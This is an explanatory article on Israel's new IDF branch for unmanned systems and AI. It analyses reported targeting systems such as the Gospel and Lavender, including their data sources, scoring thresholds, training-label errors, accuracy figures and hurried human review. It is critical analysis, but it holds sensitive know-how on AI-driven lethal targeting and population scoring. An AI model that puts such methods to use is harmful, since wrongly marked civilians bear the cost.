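# How the Israeli military's use of AI in war since October 2023 led to its AI and autonomous warfare branch

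## The September 2026 announcement and what a reader needs to know first

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF), Israel's military, is setting up a new branch for unmanned systems and artificial intelligence (AI). Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff and the IDF's highest-ranking officer, announced it on 8 September 2026 at the naval base in Haifa. He was speaking at the graduation of the 153rd naval officers' course, according to JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* (2026). By then Israel had been at war for almost three years, in Gaza, in Lebanon and with Iran. During that time, soldiers, journalists and the IDF itself had described software that recommended targets, and drones and ground robots that went in ahead of the troops.

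The IDF published the speech by its chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, in Hebrew as *נאומו המלא של הרמטכ"ל, רב-אלוף אייל זמיר* (2026). Most of its five pages concern the navy and a new submarine on its way from Germany, and three short paragraphs cover the new branch. Zamir told the graduates that he had decided in the past week to create the branch, and he called the step a historic reorganisation. *ЦАХАЛ создает войска искусственного интеллекта и роботов* (2026), from the Russian-language Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, says he signed an order, but the Hebrew text mentions only a decision concluded at his desk. The branch is to develop robotic capabilities at sea, on land and in the air, and its unmanned systems are to work beside crewed combat teams or on independent missions. Zamir wanted to inaugurate the branch during Hanukkah, which runs from 4 to 12 December in 2026.

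Zamir gave two benefits, and press reports changed both slightly. The Hebrew text promises greater operational effectiveness and the saving of human lives. CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare*, from an Israeli technology news site, has "operational activity" instead of effectiveness, which suggests more missions rather than better ones. The Israeli site Walla, in the summary of *אח"י דרקון היא הצוללת הראשונה* (2026), gave the aim as saving manpower rather than lives. Zamir did not specify whose lives he meant, but he was talking about machines that take over work from crewed units, so he probably meant soldiers' lives. Walla's version is a mistake, but a shortage of soldiers is also a reason for an army to want robots, and in July, according to JNS's *Zamir* (2026), he had warned that the IDF was close to its minimum acceptable size.

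Zamir did not name a commander, give a budget or list the existing units that would move into the branch. He also did not mention targeting software or the conditions under which a machine may open fire. Nobody would expect all these details at a graduation ceremony, but without them readers cannot tell from the announcement alone how much of the IDF's wartime AI the new branch will take over.

### What "branch" means

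The IDF has three service arms: the ground forces, the air force and the navy. Each is headed by a major general who sits on the General Staff, the body of senior officers under the chief of staff. The IDF also has regional commands, which run the fighting on a given border, and directorates, which serve the whole military in one field, such as operations, planning or communications and cyber defence. Military Intelligence, also a directorate, is especially relevant here because its signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, intercepts communications and builds many of the IDF's data tools.

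The service arms have different roles. The air force and navy train and equip their forces and also command them in battle. The ground forces headquarters mostly trains and equips troops, and the regional commands then lead them in war. So even if the new branch is a full service arm, it could either fly its own drones over Gaza or Lebanon or develop drones for others to use. Zamir spoke of building capabilities and said the navy would benefit from the branch by taking in advanced and autonomous systems, which suggests the second role, at least at sea.

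Technologies also tend to cut across this structure. Until 2026, for example, the air force launched Israel's satellites and a unit of Military Intelligence operated the reconnaissance satellites in orbit, according to The Yeshiva World's *IDF EXPANSION*. Unmanned systems and AI were similarly spread across the ground forces, air force and navy, as L'Orient Today's *Israeli army to launch 'unmanned systems and AI' branch* reports. The article, from the English edition of a Beirut newspaper, leaves out Military Intelligence, where much of the most disputed software came from.

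L'Orient Today called the new body a "fourth branch", meaning an equal of the three existing arms. The Hebrew supports this, because Zamir calls it a *zroa*, "arm", the word he also uses for the navy in the speech. A *hel*, "corps", is normally a smaller professional grouping inside the ground forces, such as the armoured corps or the artillery corps. But Israelis have always called the navy and the air force *hel* too, and Zamir himself uses both words for the navy within a few pages.

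Translation adds to the confusion. NEWSru.co.il rendered *zroa* with the Russian term *rod voysk*, which usually means a corps, such as tank troops, rather than a whole service. A month later, the site used the same term in *В ЦАХАЛе появится новый род войск для борьбы с беспилотниками* (2026) for a body that the ground forces were forming to defend against low-flying drones. A reader of both Russian articles would assume that the new branch and the anti-drone corps rank equally, but the Hebrew gives no reason to think so. The English word "branch" is even less precise because it can mean an arm, a corps or a directorate.

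"Fourth service arm" is the best reading of what Zamir called the branch for unmanned systems and AI, but its actual weight depends on who commands it and what that officer controls. In July JNS had described the coming body only as a "General Staff organizational structure", which would fit an arm or a directorate. Zamir's September speech did not promise the branch the full status he plans for a different body, the IDF's new space organisation. The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'* reported on 2 December 2026 that the space organisation would "eventually" become an independent command, with a major general on the General Staff beside the heads of the air force, the navy and the ground forces.

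The new branch is easy to confuse with a robotics unit that the IDF announced in October. Ben Kimon (2026), in *הקמת חטיבות החלל והרובוטיקה, והמפקד הראשון של חטיבת הטנקים שחזרה לחיים*, reported that a brigadier general was chosen to lead a robotics *hativa* in the Depth Command, the headquarters for operations far from Israel's borders. *Hativa* can mean a fighting brigade or a division of a headquarters staff. The English version, *Israel unveils new IDF ‘Space Force’ to prepare for warfare beyond Earth* (2026), translates it as "brigade", and The Yeshiva World translates it as "division". Either one ranks well below an arm, and in describing the appointment, Ben Kimon does not connect it to Zamir's announcement.

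### Where a person decides

CTech used the phrase "autonomous warfare" in its headline, and some other outlets adopted it. The phrase lumps together three kinds of technology that leave a person with quite different decisions to make. Suppose an armed group keeps a rocket launcher in a shed at the edge of a village, and the IDF wants to destroy it.

The IDF might find the shed with a decision-support system, which is software that gathers or ranks information and recommends an action, such as striking a target, for a person to approve or reject. The software compares aerial photographs, intercepted calls and the tracks of earlier rockets, and puts the shed on a list of proposed targets. An analyst looks at the evidence. An officer considers a collateral damage estimate, which is a forecast of how many civilians the strike will harm, and approves the attack. Then a pilot drops a bomb from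 a crewed jet. People decide whether to strike, and the software does not fire the weapon. How well their approval works as a check depends on how long they look at the evidence and how much of it they can see. The dispute over the Gospel, which reportedly recommends buildings, and Lavender, which reportedly scores people, is mainly about this check.

An unmanned system is an aircraft, vehicle or vessel with no crew aboard. In the simplest case, a soldier some kilometres away steers a drone to a target, watches through its camera, waits until a passer-by has gone, and fires. Until the last moment, the soldier can decide not to fire, much as a pilot aboard could. The term "unmanned" applies regardless of how much of the flying, searching and shooting the machine does by itself.

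An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An officer might send out a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to crash into, and set it to attack any rocket launcher it detects there within the next hour. When a crew wheels a launcher into the open, the munition recognises it and dives. The officer chose the area, the period and the type of target, but no person chose that particular launcher or the moment of attack, or watched for passers-by. Such weapons don't require recent AI. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition from the 1990s that homes in on radar signals in roughly this way.

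The three can work together. Software can propose the shed as a target, a person can still approve the strike, and an unmanned aircraft can then carry the bomb. The person may have plenty of time to decide or very little.

Zamir's phrase "independent missions" could describe a robot that carries ammunition to an outpost without an escort or a munition that picks its own targets. He went further in December 2024, when he was director general of the Defense Ministry, which was about to open its own AI and Autonomy Administration. He foresaw mixed units of soldiers and unmanned systems "or even fully autonomous units capable of making independent decisions", in the words of CTech's *A country that does not invest in AI today*. The September speech uses the word "autonomous" once, for the equipment that the navy will receive.

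When Elbit Systems, a large Israeli arms manufacturer, presented swarms of drones and robots for the IDF, its officials said that ethics require people to keep approving targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Elbit-FUSE unveils mass drone and robot swarm technology for IDF*. This is the manufacturer's view of what the IDF should do, and the IDF made no such commitment in Haifa.

### The wars since October 2023, and the one before

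On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which the attackers killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. The wars that followed overlapped, and it is easiest to take them by front:

- In Gaza, Israel began bombing the same day and sent in ground forces on a large scale on 27 October 2023. A truce held for a week that November and another from January to March 2025, and a third ceasefire began on 10 October 2025. Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians, has counted more than 70,000 Palestinians killed.
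- In Lebanon, the armed movement Hezbollah opened fire on 8 October 2023, and the two sides exchanged fire across the border for almost a year. Israel escalated sharply in September 2024, killed Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, and invaded the south, before a ceasefire on 27 November. It did not last. In June 2026 Zamir was speaking about a battalion commander and three tank crewmen who had died in Lebanon, as Israel National News reported.
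- With Iran, direct exchanges of missiles and air strikes in April and October 2024 came first. Israel then attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, in a twelve-day war that it named Operation Rising Lion. Operation Roaring Lion followed on 28 February 2026, this time with the United States in the war from the first day.

Zamir said the whole campaign had lasted more than a thousand days. It had not clearly ended when he announced the new branch. The next morning, NEWSru.co.il headed its daily summary "day 1,069 of the war" and listed operations in Lebanon and Gaza.

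All of the technology predates October 2023. Israel flew small remotely piloted aircraft over Lebanon in 1982 to find Syrian air defences, and it has used armed drones for many years. The closer precedent is the fighting in Gaza from 10 to 21 May 2021, which Israeli officers afterwards called the first AI war. They meant mainly that Military Intelligence had used software, including an early version of the Gospel, to merge data from many sources and recommend targets. Troops also flew drones in coordinated groups to look for rocket crews. The label deserves some caution, because the officers were describing the success of their own systems and whether the war was "the first" depends on what counts as AI. But it shows that the IDF had used these tools in combat, and was proud of them, more than two years before the Hamas attack.

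Israel did not create a separate arm for unmanned systems and AI after the eleven days of fighting in 2021. It decided to create one in September 2026, after a far longer and deadlier series of wars. Which parts of that wartime record led to the decision, and which parts are a warning?

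## The Gospel: recommending buildings as targets

Unit 8200 developed the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which won an innovation award in 2020, according to WYSU's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), an NPR report. The IDF publicised its AI targeting well before critics raised concerns about it, so the evidence includes accounts from officers who were proud of it as well as former colleagues who had come to distrust it.

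### Why the IDF wanted more targets

Before 2019 the IDF went into each round of fighting in Gaza with a target bank, a list of places that Military Intelligence had gathered in peacetime. The air force hit the best targets in the first days. Hamas and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, moved people and weapons out of many of the others, and after that new targets came mainly from rocket crews that revealed their positions by firing. Officers described this pattern to The Jerusalem Post (2023) during a visit to the target bank's headquarters. *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation published on 30 November 2023 by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, includes a similar account from intelligence veterans. They said the air force made 100 to 200 strikes a day and ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in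 2021.

In March 2019, early in Aviv Kochavi's term as chief of staff, Military Intelligence opened a Targets Center, as JNS's *IDF identifies 'as many targets in a month'* reported in 2022. The center brought about 200 targeting soldiers from many places into one, and electronic transfers replaced most calls on a special red telephone. The center also used AI, which officers told The Jerusalem Post cut the time needed to assemble the case against a new target from 24 hours to three minutes.

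Yossi Sariel, who took command of Unit 8200 in February 2021, had argued in a book written under a pen name that AI would "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in target production. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, describes his plans and gives the most detail on how the Gospel works. It draws on documents and accounts from more than a dozen people familiar with the IDF's systems, many of them anonymous.

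### From raw data to an approved target

Evidence that Hamas has buried a rocket launcher under a field might include satellite photographs, drone footage, an intercepted call, an informant's tip or a captured document. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024) lists all of these as sources. Dwoskin added social media profiles, underground seismic monitors and sensors on F-35 fighters. Much of this material goes into a common store that soldiers call "the pool".

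Hundreds of algorithms then search the data, each for a narrow kind of sign. Engineers trained one to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer told Dwoskin that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. The Gospel combines the algorithms' estimates and gives the analyst a set of coordinates with a suggestion that something military is there.

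It is less certain how the Gospel learns to recognise military sites. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks it probably uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which developers label the sites they already believe to be military and the algorithm looks for similar ones among the unlabelled rest. This is an educated guess, based on a Unit 8200 officer's talk about a different tool, which finds people. But the method would fit a weakness in the IDF's data. After the May 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, found that the IDF had not kept records of the candidate targets its analysts rejected, WYSU reported. An algorithm trained on such records would have many examples of confirmed launch sites but few of harmless holes in the ground that analysts had ruled out. Blaise Misztal, the institute's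 vice president for policy, said in 2023 that he hoped the IDF had fixed this.

An analyst then reviews the suggestion. Under the IDF's rules, the analyst must independently examine the basis for it, using the sources behind it and any others that are relevant, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the result. According to Dwoskin's sources, analysts needed at least two independent sources before the war, and a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate a target before it entered the bank. Early in the war, about 300 soldiers vetted recommendations in shifts around the clock. They took from three minutes to five hours to vet each one from the Gospel or from Lavender, the system that scores people.

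Five sources told +972 Magazine that the file on a private house also includes a collateral damage estimate, which officers compare with the limit in force at the time. The estimate's accuracy depends on the count of people inside. One intelligence officer told Dwoskin how his unit counted them for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the mobile phones connecting to a nearby tower, treated that as the number of people in the district, and divided it by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and the building could go to a commander for a decision.

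For example, if a district usually has 4,000 residents and an estimated 900 remain, based on phone data, its occupancy is 22.5 per cent. A building there could show green even if several displaced families had crowded into it. The officer objected that the formula ignored dead batteries and children without phones. The figures for usual residents may also have been unreliable. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the IDF had apparently put online by mistake. The data included population figures for 620 blocks of Gaza, which matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm that the IDF used these figures to plan strikes.

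After a target is approved, a senior officer enters it in the target bank, and an operational commander decides whether to bomb it. The IDF requires that commander to weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm for each strike separately. The targets centre can send the target's details to the air force and navy, or to ground commanders through a phone app called Pillar of Fire.

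### Fire Factory: turning a list into an air raid

The IDF uses a second system, Fire Factory, to plan strikes on targets the military has already approved, officials said in Bloomberg Law's *Israel Quietly Puts AI Systems at Center of Military Operations* (2023). It uses target data to calculate munition loads, rank thousands of targets, assign them to aircraft and drones, and propose a schedule. People approve both the individual targets and the raid plan, an IDF official said in the fuller version of the article in The Japan Times (2023). The Jerusalem Post quoted a colonel in the IDF's information technology division, identified only as Uri, as saying that work which used to take hours now took minutes, "with a few more minutes for human review".

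Fire Factory was first used in combat in the 2021 fighting, according to Sylvia (2025). Experts differ on where it fits in the targeting process. Tal Mimran, a lecturer at the Hebrew University who has worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that Fire Factory sorts information into categories, and he placed that step among the systems that classify possible targets. *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, places it in both target development and the matching of weapons to targets. The Jerusalem Post used the name for the whole target bank. Bloomberg's version is the most specific and came from officials describing their own system, so it is probably right about the main function, though the name may cover more than one program.

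If a bomb destroys the wrong house, the mistake was most likely in the target file, and Fire Factory would have copied it into the flight plan without rechecking the evidence. Ynet's *Seek and destroy* reports that early in the war, technologists in the target unit also wrote an app called Benji that immediately assigns a bomb, missile or shell to a target. This further shortened the time between a recommendation and a strike.

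### How many targets, and how many from the Gospel

Kochavi gave the best-known figure in June 2023, after he retired. In Ynet's *IDF possesses Matrix-like capabilities, ex-Israeli army chief says*, he said that the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza a year, but that in May 2021 its new "machine" produced 100 in a day, half of which the IDF attacked. By "machine" he meant the whole targeting directorate, with its hundreds of officers and soldiers and its AI, although later reports often credit the Gospel alone.

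A factor of about ten is a better guide to what the software and the reorganisation achieved together than the 730-fold increase that Kochavi's comparison implies if taken literally. The 730-fold figure compares a year of mostly quiet intelligence work with a day of war, when fighters move about and expose themselves. In November 2022, Kochavi told a conference that a year's worth of targets now took a month or two, JNS reported, which is a gain of six to twelve times. The officers who briefed The Jerusalem Post in 2023 described a tenfold gain, from 10 targets in ten days before 2019 to about 100.

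Only some of the targets bombed in 2021 came from these tools. The IDF struck 1,500 targets in those eleven days, and about 200 of them came from the Gospel, according to WYSU. Dwoskin reported that a Unit 8200 commander said in a talk at Tel Aviv University that the IDF had used data science to hit 450. Kochavi's rate, if it held for all eleven days, would give 550. The three numbers may count different things, but none is more than about a third of the total.

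In the war that began in October 2023, the IDF bombed much faster. The Times of Israel reported that on 2 November the IDF said it had struck more than 12,000 targets in Gaza. The IDF's *Daily Recap* (2023) counted that date as day 27 of the war, which makes the average about 444 targets a day.

| Campaign in Gaza | Targets struck | Days | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
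| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| May 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 7 October to 2 November 2023 | more than 12,000 | 27 | 444 |

The figures for the earlier campaigns come from +972 Magazine. The pace fell only a little at first. The IDF's *Operational Update* (2023) reported a total of over 15,000 by 10 November, or about 429 a day.

The figure of 12,000 covers all the targets the IDF struck, however it found them. Dwoskin later wrote that the IDF had announced that the Gospel helped it bomb 12,000 targets, but The Times of Israel, reporting at the time, gave the total and said separately that the targets centre had found some 1,200 new targets since the ground offensive began the week before. That fits the average of about 150 new targets a day in Ynet's report. At that rate, the centre would have found about 4,050 targets in 27 days, a third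 of the total. Even if the Gospel had recommended all of these and the IDF had struck every one, the other two thirds must have come from the existing target bank or from elsewhere, such as troops who spotted a target themselves.

In The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza* (2023), published the same day, an intelligence official said that the target bank's work had led to over 11,000 strikes and that 90 per cent of the targets were being found and struck in real time. That would mean some 367 new targets a day, more than twice Ynet's figure, though he may have meant only the days since the ground invasion. The IDF had not published how many strikes began with a recommendation from the Gospel.

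### Power targets

+972 Magazine and Local Call interviewed seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, all anonymous, and also used official statements and testimony from Gaza. Their sources sorted the targets that Israeli aircraft struck into four rough groups. "Tactical" targets are ordinary military ones such as rocket launchers and weapons stores, and "underground" targets are mainly tunnels. The third group is family homes, targeted because a suspected member of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lives there. "Power targets" (*matarot otzem* in Hebrew) are high-rises and public buildings such as universities, banks and government offices.

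Power targets caused the most controversy. Three of the sources, who had helped plan or carry out strikes on such targets in the past, said the aim was to frighten the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The buildings always had some link to an armed group, such as an office on one floor, but one source called the floor "an excuse" for destruction. The IDF Spokesperson said on 11 October 2023 that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets struck in the first five days of the war, or 49 per cent, were power targets.

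The count of 1,329 power targets is reliable because it came from the IDF itself, but the purpose of the strikes is less certain. The sources who explained that purpose were speaking mostly about earlier operations. In May 2021 the IDF struck only nine power targets, all of them high-rises. In October 2023 it counted 494 in two neighbourhoods, Shuja'iyya and Al-Furqan, so it was probably using the term for many smaller buildings as well. The sources' explanation may therefore not apply to all 1,329 targets. The air force's chief of staff, Omer Tishler, told reporters that each attack had a legitimate military target, but also that the air force was hitting whole neighbourhoods "on a large scale and not in a surgical manner".

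The sources also said that before this war the IDF attacked power targets only after the residents had left. +972 Magazine found at least two cases since October 2023 in which strikes brought down residential high-rises without warning. One was the twelve-storey Al-Taj building on 25 October, where residents said about 120 people lay under the rubble. The magazine assumed that these buildings were power targets but did not establish it.

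The investigation's four groups of targets describe what aircraft struck, and none of its sources said that the Gospel picked out the power targets. Human Rights Watch, citing media reports, nevertheless wrote that the Gospel identifies all four groups. Dwoskin's sources suggest that in the first days the IDF used the target bank it had built up over years, then turned to the Gospel for hundreds more targets when that ran low. Some of the older entries may have started as the Gospel's suggestions, but people made the decision to attack so many power targets. The evidence linking the Gospel to attacks on family homes is stronger. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that it automatically recommends private residences where suspected fighters live, and that this helped the IDF to bomb the homes of junior members, whom it had seldom pursued there before.

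### The IDF's reply and the work of the analyst

The IDF told +972 Magazine that it attacks military targets and not civilians, that Hamas fights from civilian buildings, and that Israeli forces had given warnings before attacks, including more than 25,000 live phone calls. It did not answer questions about specific strikes. The IDF published a fuller answer about the software on a page in June 2024, which it last updated on 19 October 2026, six weeks after Zamir announced the new branch. The IDF says on that page that it is "completely false" that the Gospel or Lavender selects targets autonomously. It also says that a suggestion from the Gospel cannot be the only basis for a target and that the analyst must explore it thoroughly.

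The magazine's sources agreed that a person looks at every target before an attack, so much of this denial addresses a claim they did not make. They complained that the person "need not spend a lot of time" on it. One soldier from the targeting directorate said that he and his colleagues worked from a checklist, without time to examine targets in depth, and that superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, doubts that the system was as sophisticated and autonomous as reports implied, but this does not refute the complaint that people reviewed targets hurriedly.

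Both accounts can be true, because the IDF's rules set out what analysts must do, while the soldiers describe what they did under pressure. The reported time for a check ranges from three minutes to five hours. Five hours allows for a real investigation. Three minutes might be enough to confirm a rocket launcher on fresh drone footage, but it seems too short for an analyst to check independently why a particular family's house was on the list.

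The IDF's measure of success makes the human check harder to judge. Its statement of 2 November 2023, as translated in Defense Mirror's *The Truth About Israel's "Gospel"*, said the goal was a "complete match" between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. A high rate of agreement could mean that the software is accurate, or that tired analysts have stopped disagreeing with it. Mimran told WYSU that officers under pressure would be tempted to "flow with the machine". The Jerusalem Post reported that Colonel Uri was sometimes satisfied with "traceability, not explainability" for complex AI, meaning that he wanted to be able to follow and monitor the critical steps without understanding everything inside the model. To test whether the checks work, one would want to know how often analysts reject a suggestion and how often the targets they accept turn out to be wrong. The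 IDF gives neither figure on its page.

### Did speed lower the quality of intelligence?

Before the war, officers told The Jerusalem Post in April 2023 that standards were higher than ever, and officials said in July that precision had sharply reduced mistakes. The newspaper supported this by citing the small number of civilian deaths in recent operations, such as a series of drone strikes in Jenin. Those operations were carefully prepared and far smaller than a campaign against 444 targets a day.

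Dwoskin found that senior people in Unit 8200 had been arguing about quality for years. An internal audit had shown that some tools for processing Arabic failed to recognize important slang, and that one was less accurate than a human officer. For example, Hamas members often used *batikh*, "watermelon", as code for a bomb, and the software could not distinguish coded conversations from talk about fruit. The Gospel builds on the output of other programs, so if a language tool misinterprets a phone call, the mistake can become one of the reasons for suspecting a building.

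Analysts could click through to the evidence behind a prediction, but senior commanders could not easily do so. According to former officers, the reports commanders received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one former official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew. This weakens the claim that several layers of approval protect against the software's mistakes, because a commander who cannot see where a finding came from has no reason to look harder at the doubtful ones. Not knowing the source also makes errors difficult to trace.

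The most direct testimony about skipped checks concerns Lavender. An intelligence officer said that soldiers sometimes acted on its output without the required corroboration. The evidence on the Gospel is about haste and weak inputs, and no published test compares its targets with those that analysts find unaided. The IDF told Dwoskin that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process", but gave no numbers. Mimran, who thinks Western armies must adopt AI, called the technology a game-changer for pace but said he did not think it was one for quality. The evidence supports him on pace and gives good reason for concern about quality, but it does not show how often the Gospel was wrong.

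Some former commanders made the broader charge that enthusiasm for AI helped Hamas surprise Israel on 7 October. Under Sariel and other intelligence leaders, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists and removed several leaders who were thought to resist AI. By 7 October, 60 per cent of its staff worked in engineering and technical jobs, twice the share of a decade earlier. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plan for breaking through the border, but she could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. However, people who lost an internal argument or need to explain a disaster have reasons to blame the new technology, and commanders can ignore an analyst whether or not their unit uses AI.

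Other sources also support the charge. In a chapter for the IDF's own publishing house, Guterman, Siman Tov and Eran trace the loss of Israel's ability to warn of war to decades of conceptual, structural and technological change. Assaf Heller, a reserve officer, argues in the same book that Military Intelligence grew weaker at strategic thinking while its technical and operational skills improved. Both chapters describe a decline that began long before the Gospel, so the software can account for at most part of it.

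Military Intelligence has since set up a separate command centre to watch for signs of attack from any direction, according to Ynet's *This is how the IDF's 'target bank' was built for Iran* (2026). By March 2026 it had also added people to its targeting teams, and its list of targets in Iran had grown by hundreds of per cent in less than a year.

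## Lavender and Where's Daddy?: scoring and tracking people

The most serious accusations about the IDF's wartime AI concern Lavender, a system that reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) revealed the system on 3 April 2024, in another joint investigation with Local Call. The article also revealed Where's Daddy?, a tool that reportedly alerts officers when a listed person enters a given place, often the family home. Yuval Abraham, who wrote the article, relied mainly on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to produce targets. He also had footage of a lecture by a Unit 8200 commander. Fortune (2024) noted that the magazine shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's coverage does not independently confirm them.

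### Why the IDF wanted a longer list of people

In earlier wars the IDF used the term "human target" only for senior commanders. Its lawyers allowed it to kill such a man at home even if civilians were there, but officers first had to prove his rank, find his address and phone number, and confirm that he was home. They could do this for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the six officers said, the IDF gave the same status to every member of Hamas's military wing, however junior. The IDF could now attack tens of thousands of people, most of whom it had not identified. Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, according to a senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B.

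*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, traces the change to an order that the military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October, while Israelis were still fighting Hamas inside Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers strike thousands of fighters and sites that had never been a priority. The reporters reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. Their evidence is much broader than the other investigation's interviews with six officers, and both investigations found that the IDF had begun to pursue ordinary Hamas members in their homes.

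### From known members to a score

Lavender's developers started with people whom Israeli intelligence already considered members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The system looked for features these people shared in the surveillance data, then searched for the same features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, described a very similar "target machine" in his book without naming Lavender. He listed features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known fighter, changing phones every few months and moving house often. He wrote that people choose the first features and the machine later finds more by itself.

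None of these features is strong evidence alone. A man may be in a chat group with a fighter because they are cousins, and almost everyone moves house in a war. The system combines many weak signs into a score from 1 to 100. The officers said almost every resident received a score.

Someone then has to decide which score is high enough. In his 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the officer who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified only as Colonel Yoav, said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He said the IDF first used the tool in the May 2021 fighting and that it helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Human Rights Watch believes he was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

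If the threshold is 80, everyone with a score of 80 or more goes on the list. Lowering it to 70 adds people whose identification is less certain, which probably raises the list's error rate. B. said that on days when his unit ran out of names, superiors shouted for more targets and the unit attacked "at a lower threshold".

B. said that 37,000, the best-known figure about Lavender, was the peak of a number that changed all the time. It counts the people the system marked as potential targets, not those the IDF attacked. By 10 November 2023 the IDF had struck some 15,000 targets of every kind, including tunnels and rocket launchers, so it could not by then have bombed a separate home for each person on such a list.

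### Learning from the wrong examples

Human Rights Watch identified the method in the lecture as positive-unlabelled learning, which it thinks the Gospel probably uses too. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) describe it the same way in *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, an interview with a lawyer and a computer scientist who have studied Lavender through published reports. The developers have no group of confirmed civilians to train the system on, so the traits it associates with members depend heavily on whom they label as members.

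A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, who put out fires and dig people out of rubble.

Suppose, for example, that the developers label 1,000 people as members, but 100 of them are civil defence workers. All 100 regularly phone the same dispatch room, and none of the 900 fighters do. If one person in 500 across the whole population phones that room, such calls are 50 times as common among the labelled "members", and the system learns to treat them as a sign of membership. A rescuer whom nobody had suspected now gets a higher score, and so might the mechanic who repairs the ambulances. More surveillance data would not help, because the mistake is in the definition of a member.

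Checking the results may not expose the problem either. If the checkers also count civil defence workers as Hamas, they will record the rescuer as a correct identification.

The sources said Lavender also sometimes mistakenly marked police officers, fighters' relatives, people who shared a fighter's name and nickname, and people with a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. B. said that most of the mistakes happened when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. Cleaner training examples would not prevent those mistakes, because the system might be right about the member but wrong about who was carrying the phone.

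### What "90 per cent accurate" means

According to the sources, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged 90 per cent of the identifications correct. The IDF then approved sweeping use of the lists, and officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or ask why the system had chosen a name.

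If 10 per cent of 37,000 marked names are wrong, 3,700 people are wrongly marked. Sampling error makes that figure uncertain. With a sample of 300 people, for example, the usual margin of error would give a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000. A bigger uncertainty is what the staff counted as correct. The magazine writes in one place that they checked for "affiliation with Hamas" and in another that the wrong 10 per cent were not in its military wing. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so a ministry clerk could be affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. If the staff used the looser test, more than 3,700 of the people marked were not fighters. The 10 per cent error rate also applies only to the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample.

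"90 per cent accurate" can also mean that a system is right about 90 per cent of members and 90 per cent of everyone else. In an invented population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are members, such a system would correctly mark 27,000 members. It would also wrongly mark 97,000 people, or 10 per cent of the 970,000 others.

| | 90% of marked names are right | Right about 90% of each group (illustration) |
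|---|---|---|
| People marked | 37,000 | 124,000 |
| Members among them | 33,300 | 27,000 |
| Others among them | 3,700 | 97,000 |
| Share wrongly marked | 10% | 78% |

The second system does so badly because non-members outnumber members by 32 to 1, so even a small error rate among non-members produces many errors.

The officers' account fits the first column, because the staff drew their sample from names that Lavender had already marked. But that standard is hard to meet. In the illustration, a system that finds 27,000 members can wrongly mark only 3,000 of the 970,000 other people, or about 0.3 per cent. What the officers said about shared phones and loose labels gives reason to doubt that Lavender did so well, unless the checkers were lenient. The sample also could not show how many members Lavender missed.

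### Twenty seconds of review

B. said that after the approval he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target and processed dozens a day. His only task at this stage was to check that the person was a man, often by voice. Officers assumed that Hamas and Islamic Jihad had no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant Lavender had made a mistake. The check could not catch cases where Lavender had wrongly marked a man.

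Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers vetted the two systems' recommendations early in the war, so each would have had about 41 minutes of work. The longest check in the same report took five hours. At that rate, the soldiers would have needed 185,000 hours in total, or 77 eight-hour shifts each. The IDF could not review a list this long thoroughly and also attack at the pace commanders demanded.

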